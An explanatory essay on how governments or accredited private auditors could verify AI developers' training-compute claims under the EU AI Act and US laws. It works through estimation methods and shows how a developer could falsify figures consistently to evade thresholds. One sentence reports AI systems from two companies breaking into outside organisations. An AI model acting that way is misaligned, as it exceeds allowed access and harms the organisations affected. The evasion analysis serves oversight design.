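# Government inspectors or accredited private auditors for verifying AI compute claims

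## AI compute claims and how an outsider can check them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An AI chip performs hundreds of trillions of them each second, a rate written as FLOP/s. Training one of the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written such numbers into law as compute thresholds, above which a law presumes risk or imposes duties. A compute claim is a developer's statement of how much training compute a model used, or that the model stayed below a threshold. These laws give such claims legal weight.

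Developers currently count the compute they use, and two kinds of outsider could check that count. A government inspector is an official, or an expert appointed and paid by a public body, who checks claims under public authority. An accredited private auditor is a private organisation that a recognised body has found competent and independent enough to check such claims.

Some of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as accounting. An audit compares a claim with evidence and ends in an opinion on whether the claim is correct. An inspection is a first-hand examination of machines, premises or records, usually by someone with a legal right to see them. An accreditation body assesses, approves and supervises auditors, but does not audit developers. A check's level of assurance is how much confidence it justifies, given the evidence examined and the deception it could detect. An auditor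 who has read a developer's spreadsheet and an inspector who has taken logs from the chips may both conclude that a figure is right, but the inspector's conclusion deserves much more trust.

### What depends on the figure

The European Union's AI Act has a class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable general models, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU market. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

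The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how providers should estimate and report compute. A provider gives its figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated. Since developers allocate their chips before a big run starts, the Commission expects an estimate before the run. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them.

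In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher. As enacted, it treats a general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. It puts the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Some critics think the European threshold of 10^25 is out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They argued that 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments to the Act that entered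 into force on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold was therefore still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

A false compute figure does more damage than most false statements to a regulator, because the figure often determines which companies the regulator oversees. A company that understates its compute can drop out of the regime altogether, whereas one that exaggerates its safety testing still owes incident reports, and officials still know that its model exists and what class it belongs to. In the EU, a company would usually make the false claim by staying silent, since providers don't have to notify officials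 of models below 10^25 FLOP. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still keep technical documentation, including training compute and energy use, that officials can request. Open-source models are exempt from that duty under certain conditions, unless they are in the systemic-risk class. An open-source developer that understated its compute could therefore escape the duty to keep the records that would reveal the understatement.

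The European Commission can still designate such a model on grounds other than compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also fine a provider that failed to notify it, but someone has to become suspicious before either happens.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One estimate starts from the model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips run a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

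training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter at every step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so the correct input is the number of active parameters. The rule also omits most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage. That compute grows with the length of the passage.

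The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP/s, which the manufacturer publishes. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the developer achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive or for an earlier step to finish.

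Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can serve as an example. It dates from 2024 and is well behind the current frontier, but Meta published the inputs for both estimates. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's model card puts the training time at 30.84 million hours on H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the period. (Chips and time come already multiplied together in that number.) The H100's peak rate in the 16-bit number format is 989 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 40%:

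30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The results differ by about 16%. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation, which accounts for attention and the small share of very long training texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25. For regulatory use, they recommend making both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower value. Here that gives about 4.1 × 10^25.

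The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain part of the estimate. At 20% utilisation the same chip-hours yield 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60% they yield 6.6 × 10^25. Even so, Llama 3.1 405B could have stayed under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if Meta had run its chips at about 9% of peak, far below typical utilisation. A run of fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit format could not have crossed that threshold even at perfect efficiency. Anyone who can establish the chip-hours and the number format can therefore calculate a firm upper limit on training compute without learning anything about the model's design.

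### Why honest estimates disagree

Few cases are as clear-cut as Llama. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to make both. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the gap can reach a factor of two.

Part of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the utilisation rate, and part comes from number formats. The H100 and similar chips run roughly twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format is off by about a factor of two. Many developers also mix formats within a single run. The machine-based estimate also counts any other work the chips were doing. If a chip trains one model while serving another to users, its operator has no good way to measure the utilisation of each separately.

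People also disagree about what to count. The Act refers to cumulative compute, which the European Commission generally takes to mean all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has one model write 100 practice examples, keeps the best ten to train another and does not publish the data, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for failed experiments, testing and the original training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate. Erben and colleagues would have left out reusable synthetic data entirely, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which documents in a dataset a machine wrote. Two competent people could thus report different totals from the same records of the same training run. The differences may grow as developers move work out of the first big run. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a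 fifth of the compute for its R1 model in later stages of training.

The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate compute by any method, so long as the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainties. This margin seems reasonable for a forecast made before training starts, but it blurs the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could likewise conceal a true figure above the threshold. In that range, it is very hard to distinguish a developer that deliberately understates its figure by a fifth from one that made an honest estimate.

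### Checking a figure that a developer has declared

The easiest check is to ask for both estimates and see whether they agree. Erben and colleagues call this concordance and think it highly feasible, since the Act already lets the Commission ask providers for the inputs. A regulator can add a third estimate from electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Llama's 30.84 million hours correspond to at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, before cooling and the rest of the data centre. The regulator can reverse this calculation to convert a meter reading into chip-hours, and then convert the chip-hours into FLOP. The energy data must be detailed enough to separate the training run from other electricity use on the site.

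Concordance is a weak test for deliberate fraud, partly because it tolerates large gaps between estimates. The study's example of an implausible mismatch is a gap of more than tenfold. A developer whose true figure was 4 × 10^25, and who doctored only one of its two estimates to get below 10^25, would show a gap of about fourfold.

A developer could make the two compute estimates agree by falsifying both the token count and the GPU-hours. Suppose it trained a model exactly like Llama 3.1 405B and wanted to stay under the threshold. It could declare 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 6.8 million H100-hours instead of 30.84 million. Each formula is a simple product, so each result shrinks in proportion to the false input. Both estimates would then be about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, closer to each other than the estimates from the true figures. If the developer also supplies the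 energy figure, it can reduce that to match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

So it matters who produced the evidence. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which keep their own records for billing and performance monitoring. A regulator could use these records to learn how many chips a customer had, for how long, and what kind of network connected them. The use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months is fairly clear evidence of a large training run. In the example above, the cloud provider's invoice for 30.84 million chip-hours would show that the declaration was false.

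Cloud records also have limits. Chip-hours multiplied by an assumed utilisation give only an upper bound on a customer's training compute, since the customer may have used part of the time for something else. A determined developer could split a run across several cloud providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the legal basis for demanding these records under the AI Act is unclear. The records also lose much of their value as independent evidence when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. This is a serious limit because several of the largest AI developers own their data centres. A softer option is for developers to voluntarily request records from their cloud provider as proof of compliance, which would help honest firms but do little about dishonest ones.

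Two further checks don't rely on records from the developer or the cloud provider. The first uses test results. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, in a fairly regular way, so a regulator could make a rough estimate of a model's compute from its test results and look harder at any model that seems too good for what its developer declared. But better training methods lower the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, so an efficient new developer would appear to have understated its compute. The method can therefore do little more than help a regulator decide which models to investigate. The second check relies on employees to report false claims. A large training run involves many employees, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to those who report breaches.

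### Training runs that nobody declared

Everything so far assumes a declared run with a figure to test. An auditor checking for under-reporting, where the developer declares a run but gives too low a figure, needs evidence about that one job. Ruling out undeclared runs requires showing that no other large job took place, which no amount of documentation about the declared run can do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, further divides the second task into two cases. In the first, a developer might hide a run inside a data centre that the authorities know about. The remedy is to account for everything the data centre's chips did, much as nuclear inspectors account for all the nuclear material at a plant. In the second, the developer might use a data centre or scattered chips that the authorities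 do not know about and must first find.

A developer can also cheat by declaring the main run truthfully but leaving out a later stage, the compute used to generate synthetic data, or a second run whose results it merged into the same model. This may be more likely than either understating a declared run or hiding a run entirely. It counts as under-reporting, but an auditor needs the methods for undeclared runs to catch it, because the missing compute was never in the documents.

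Erben and colleagues suggest that governments find unknown runs by requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. Governments could also keep a map of large clusters, built from company announcements, chip sales, energy data and, more intrusively, satellite images. A map is practical because relatively few organisations own enough chips for a run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It must include fairly small clusters, though. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which have about a sixth of that peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size passes 10^25 FLOP in eighteen days.

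Some researchers want to use the chips themselves to collect the evidence. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a random sample of chips and re-run parts of the training to check that every saved copy came from a declared run. A copy that matched no transcript would reveal an undeclared run, and re-running the training from a falsified transcript would not reproduce the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales so that no one could keep a secret stock outside the sample.

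A scheme like this would address both under-reporting and undeclared runs, and would give much more assurance than any comparison of documents, but it does not exist yet. Shavit presented it as a design with open technical problems, and noted that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the security features it needs. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still judged that monitoring on or next to the chip could probably be circumvented until research had advanced substantially. They considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, but of uncertain effect. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are in on the deception and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

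### What each check needs to see

Stronger checks generally need more sensitive material. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard model architecture and dataset size as proprietary, while utilisation rates are usually less sensitive. This is one reason they prefer the machine-based estimate for regulation. They also suggest accepting averages, because separate logs for every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster are unwieldy. However, averages are easier to fabricate than individual logs. The sensitivity ratings in the table are based on what the material contains, and technical methods that keep secrets hidden from the person checking could eventually lower some of them.

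| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on the model: parameters, architecture, token counts | The estimate from parameters and tokens | A consistent set of false figures; omitted stages of training | High: developers may treat these details as trade secrets |
| Documents on the hardware: chip numbers, training time, average utilisation | The estimate from chips and time; comparison with the first estimate | A consistent set of false figures | Moderate |
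| Energy records | A third estimate, independent if it comes from the electricity supplier | Other work on the same site, which blurs the reading | Low to moderate |
| Billing records from cloud providers | Chip-hours, and so a ceiling on training compute | Runs split across providers; developers that own their data centres | Moderate: client confidentiality |
| Logs from chips and clusters | Actual utilisation; which jobs ran and when | Edited logs, unless secure hardware protects them | High: they can reveal training methods and schedules |
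| Site access | The number and type of chips; meters and logs at their source | Past use, if the inspector sees only the machines; other sites | High: physical security and other customers' work |
| Code, training data and saved versions of the model | Re-running part of the training to test the declared history | Undeclared runs, unless an inspector can also account for the chips | Very high: enough to copy the model |

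## The case for government inspectors

The developer making a compute claim holds the best evidence on it, such as chip logs and saved versions of the model, and won't volunteer that evidence if it has understated its figure. Supporters of government inspection argue that only a public authority can reliably obtain the evidence, because a statute can require the developer to hand over its records and can penalize false answers. A private auditor sees only what its contract with the developer allows.

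Another argument for government inspectors is that their salaries don't depend on what they find. Private auditors are subject to fee dependence, which means they rely on income from the party they audit. If an auditor concludes that a model crossed 10^25 FLOP, its client faces new legal duties and can hire a different auditor the next year.

The case for government inspectors is strongest for training runs that developers have not declared. A developer will not pay an auditor to find a run it is hiding, and an auditor without a client has no right to demand records from anyone. A state can give its officials the power to question chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity companies and to compare their answers. It can also fine the developer or take the model off the market. If officials do the job badly, legislators can summon them and courts can overturn their decisions.

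### Gottheimer and the proposals in Congress

For much of 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, argued for mandatory government review. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before sharing them with other trusted partners. Gottheimer replied in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He wrote that good companies would cooperate, but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

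He has also said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter Amuse on X, which drew on reporting in the Washington Examiner. The main rival bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, relies on private assessors that the Commerce Department would license. Gottheimer's commission had already declined in June to support a discussion draft from the same sponsors, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported. In November he gave two reasons for his view. Outside testers, he said, lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. (A security clearance is a government's finding that a person or firm may be trusted with classified information.)

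MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Gottheimer introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

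The NSA would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than check compute figures. Gottheimer's point about clearances is much weaker for compute, because testing a model for weapons knowledge may require classified information, while counting chip-hours mostly requires access to commercial secrets. His point about companies that don't cooperate applies fully, since a voluntary check on compute would miss the developers that had something to hide.

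Other American proposals deal more directly with compute. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a bill from Don Beyer, Lawler and Sara Jacobs under which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would make developers disclose details of the computing power used in training. The agency could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The bill would exempt "fully open-source" models. An earlier Senate bill, S.5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing infrastructure. The office could have compared a developer's claims with records of its hardware, but the bill never became law.

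### The European Union's powers, step by step

In the European Union, the European Commission already has legal powers over developers and exercises them through its AI Office.

Officials who doubted a compute figure would begin with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq, the Commission can require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information necessary to show that it complies. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list what the provider has to send, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Officials could use the documentation to compare different estimates of training compute.

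If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may itself evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Before asking for access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through APIs (the interfaces by which outside software uses a model), but leaves the details to later rules. The Commission set out those details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Officials may ask for the model's weights (the learned values of its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not use technical restrictions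 to obstruct the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the officials do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the logging rule on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He argued that a provider able to watch the Commission's tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. The same reasoning applies to a compute check, because a developer that knew which chip logs the officials had opened would know which ones it could still safely alter. One drawback of the rule is that a developer that has switched off its logging has no record of its own showing what the officials copied.

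The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call or public procurement, or from its scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and commit to protecting confidential information. Under these rules, a recent contract with the provider counts against an expert, whereas a private auditor normally earns its income from such contracts.

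A developer that doubts an expert's independence or competence can submit "reasoned observations" but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails to meet the legal criteria.

Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.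 A developer that gave a false figure in 2026 could still be fined in the 2030s, when some of the employees who knew about it may have left and feel freer to talk.

### What these powers could reveal about compute

In the earlier example, a developer trained a copy of Llama 3.1 405B and understated its tokens and chip-hours in proportion. The documents it sends under Article 91 would agree with one another. With access to the weights, officials could count the model's parameters, which the developer reported truthfully, but they could not simply read off the number of training tokens. Access to the hosting infrastructure would cover the data centre where the model runs now, which may not be the one where the developer trained it.

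To expose the lie, officials would need the training logs or the cloud provider's invoices. Access at the level of the developer's employees may well cover the logs, but the regulation refers to access to the model and doesn't mention logs. The invoices are harder to get because Article 91 is addressed to model providers, not cloud companies. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. The Commission thus appears to lack the power to visit the data centre where the training took place, which is the most obvious way for an inspector to check compute.

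A legislature could grant officials every power that supporters of government inspectors have in mind, but the EU has not. Its officials have strong powers to examine a known model, weaker powers to reconstruct how much computation went into it, and still weaker powers to search for a hidden run.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

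The letters to those companies are good evidence for public inspection. A private auditor can't question a company that hasn't hired it, and these companies had avoided contact even with the regulator. But the AI Office already knew about the companies, so the letters don't show that it could find an unknown developer.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The requests did not in themselves mean that a company had broken the law.

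That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents in the summer in which the two companies' AI systems broke into outside organisations. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones. Either way, the AI Office had judged the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, and officials demanded more, which supporters say only a state can do.

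The episode also started a dispute about when the Act applies to a model. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have trouble checking the compute figure for a large model that a developer keeps for internal use.

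These requests reportedly concerned security, evaluation, monitoring and copyright, not training compute. There is no public record of the Commission or any other authority verifying a developer's compute figure.

### How independent and accountable officials are

Officials don't depend on fees, but they can still be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised a plan for government officials and industry executives to design a review of new models together. She noted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, works through voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was writing about safety testing, but a compute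 inspector who needed the developer's goodwill to see any logs would be in much the same position.

The EU too prefers to start with cooperation, though it has legal powers it can use if that fails. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". These talks may get quick answers from honest developers, but they also give dishonest ones time to prepare. Even if officials wanted to be stricter, the AI Office's projected staffing looks inadequate for the work, according to a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

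Uuk considered the draft rules on experts weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, whereas the Commission only has to consider an AI expert's recent contracts. The focus on contracts also leaves out research funding, access to a developer's computing power and seats on advisory boards. The final regulation added the declarations of interest Uuk had asked for, but not the 12-month ban he wanted on joining a developer after an evaluation. An expert could therefore still be lenient with a possible future employer.

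He also noted that the draft did not require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations. The final text doesn't either, so Europeans might never learn whether the Commission had checked a particular compute figure, or what it found. Courts could still review a fine, but the public would find it much harder to notice if officials had bungled an inspection or never carried it out.

### An American duty that lasted less than fifteen months

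A government can also give up powers it already has. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and large computing clusters, including the clusters' location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

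The reporting duty ended without a vote in Congress. Such gaps do particular harm to compute verification, because reports on runs and clusters build up a record that officials can use to check later claims. A developer that bought its chips during a gap may never appear in that record. Trump's June 2026 order did not restore the duty. It offers developers a voluntary scheme and, according to MeriTalk, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

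Supporters of public inspection can reply that the weakness lay in the executive order. If Biden had used the same order to make developers hire private auditors, Trump could have ended that duty too by revoking it. A statute is harder to remove because the legislature has to act, slowly and in public. The EU's experience offers some support for this reply, though it also shows that legislators can postpone statutory duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal went through months of negotiation, and the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models in Articles 91 to 93, as Lawfare notes.

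Congress has yet to pass such a statute for American developers. Gottheimer's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and he would then have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be more receptive because Democrats gained seats in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which is still short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Even if a statute passes, an administration that dislikes it can weaken it by leaving inspectors' posts empty or never sending developers a request.

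## The case for accredited private auditors

An auditing firm can hire engineers at market salaries as soon as clients want audits, without waiting for a legislature to create inspectors' posts or an administration to fill them. It can also change its methods when a new chip makes the old ones unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private auditing profession for AI partly so that society doesn't rely entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and agility that the work demands.

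A contract can also give private auditors access that government inspectors can't get under a statute. The European Commission apparently can't enter the data centre where a developer trained its model. The developer, however, can let its auditor into every site it uses, in any country that allows the visit, and can ask its cloud providers to release their billing records. One firm could then report on a training run spread over three countries, and regulators in Europe and California could both use its findings.

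Developers may prefer a private auditor because they fear that officials would leak their chip logs or pass them to other agencies. A private auditor could read the logs on the developer's premises and give the government only the total and an opinion on it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories. But any outsider who sees the logs could leak them, including a private auditor. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists information security risks, cost and damage to a company's reputation among the drawbacks of outside reviews.

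Compute may also suit private auditing better than safety does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Unlike safety, compute has an agreed unit, and two competent auditors with the same logs and counting rules should arrive at nearly the same total.

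### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic described a system they called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes developers must achieve but leaves the methods open. It licenses private bodies to check whether developers achieve those outcomes. These bodies compete for developers' business, and one that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

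For compute, the required outcome might be that every declared figure is within 10% of the true total. One auditor might work from chip logs and another from electricity meters and cloud invoices. The state wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better, because it could re-measure a few cases and see whose figures were right.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of system, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In Fathom's version, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, developers that opt in gain partial protection from legal liability. Fathom leaves out the part of Hadfield and Clark's design that would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Without such penalties, an IVO that found a false compute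 figure could refuse to certify it, but would probably lose the client's fees as a result.

Fathom's supporters think the alternative is worse. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom staff member, argues that outsiders now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. That is certainly true of compute figures, but an opt-in scheme would change it only for developers that opted in.

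### How much assurance a compute claim needs

A licence shows who may audit, but not how far anyone should trust a particular audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that clear:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best.
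- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. The authors want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers a wider range of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. The authors call for research and trials to make both possible.

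The AAL levels were designed for claims about safety and security, so applying them to compute takes some inference. AAL-1 is probably enough for a small developer that declares 10^24 FLOP and rents few chips. The developer would have to have used ten times what it declared to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its documents would have to conceal a very large number of chip-hours.

A developer slightly over that threshold could appear to be under it by falsely declaring 9 × 10^24. AAL-1 would be too weak to catch this because it relies on the developer's own documents. At AAL-2, the auditor could get the chip-hours from the cloud provider and examine how the developer divided its chips among projects. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the things auditors should see. A total below 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit format would show that the developer was under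 the threshold. For the American threshold of 10^26, the limit would be about 28 million.

A training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 6.3 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The same chip-hours at full utilisation would give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the invoice alone can't confirm the developer's claim. The auditor also needs the true utilisation rate, which comes from logs that the developer may control, and needs to know that no stage of training is missing. To exclude edited logs and missing stages, the auditor would need something like AAL-4. An auditor working today could report finding no sign of understatement in a claim this close to the threshold, but could not rule it out.

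An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For example, a developer could pass an audit at 9 × 10^24 in March and cross the threshold in April by training the same model further.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They would gain from a large auditing profession, but they openly acknowledge its limits, including that high-assurance audits aren't yet possible, which a firm eager to sell such audits would be unlikely to advertise.

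### California's two tiers, and Illinois

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that made California the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts or sells a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. SB 813 lets auditors voluntarily apply to the agency for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs) by showing that they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

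AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from taking an audit where a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's training cluster would have to wait a year before auditing that cluster's compute figures. The rule does not cover former employees who had no material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Brundage and colleagues would also require a waiting period for auditors who move to a developer.

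Newsom brought some deadlines forward by about a year in Executive Order N-9-26, which he signed on 18 September. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. Mondaq gives the deadline for opening the register of auditors as 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another. Either date would leave auditors at least 13 months to register before the duty begins. Newsom also asked in the order for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices.

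Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and a developer that commissions one chooses the auditor and would normally pay. SB 813 gives developers some incentive by making an audit relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues over harm from the model.

These laws barely cover compute figures. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A developer's procedure for counting compute might qualify, since California's frontier law has a compute threshold. But an auditor can find a counting procedure sound without recalculating the total for any model. And a developer that claims to be below the threshold can say the frontier law doesn't apply to it, which leaves the auditor with few controls to assess.

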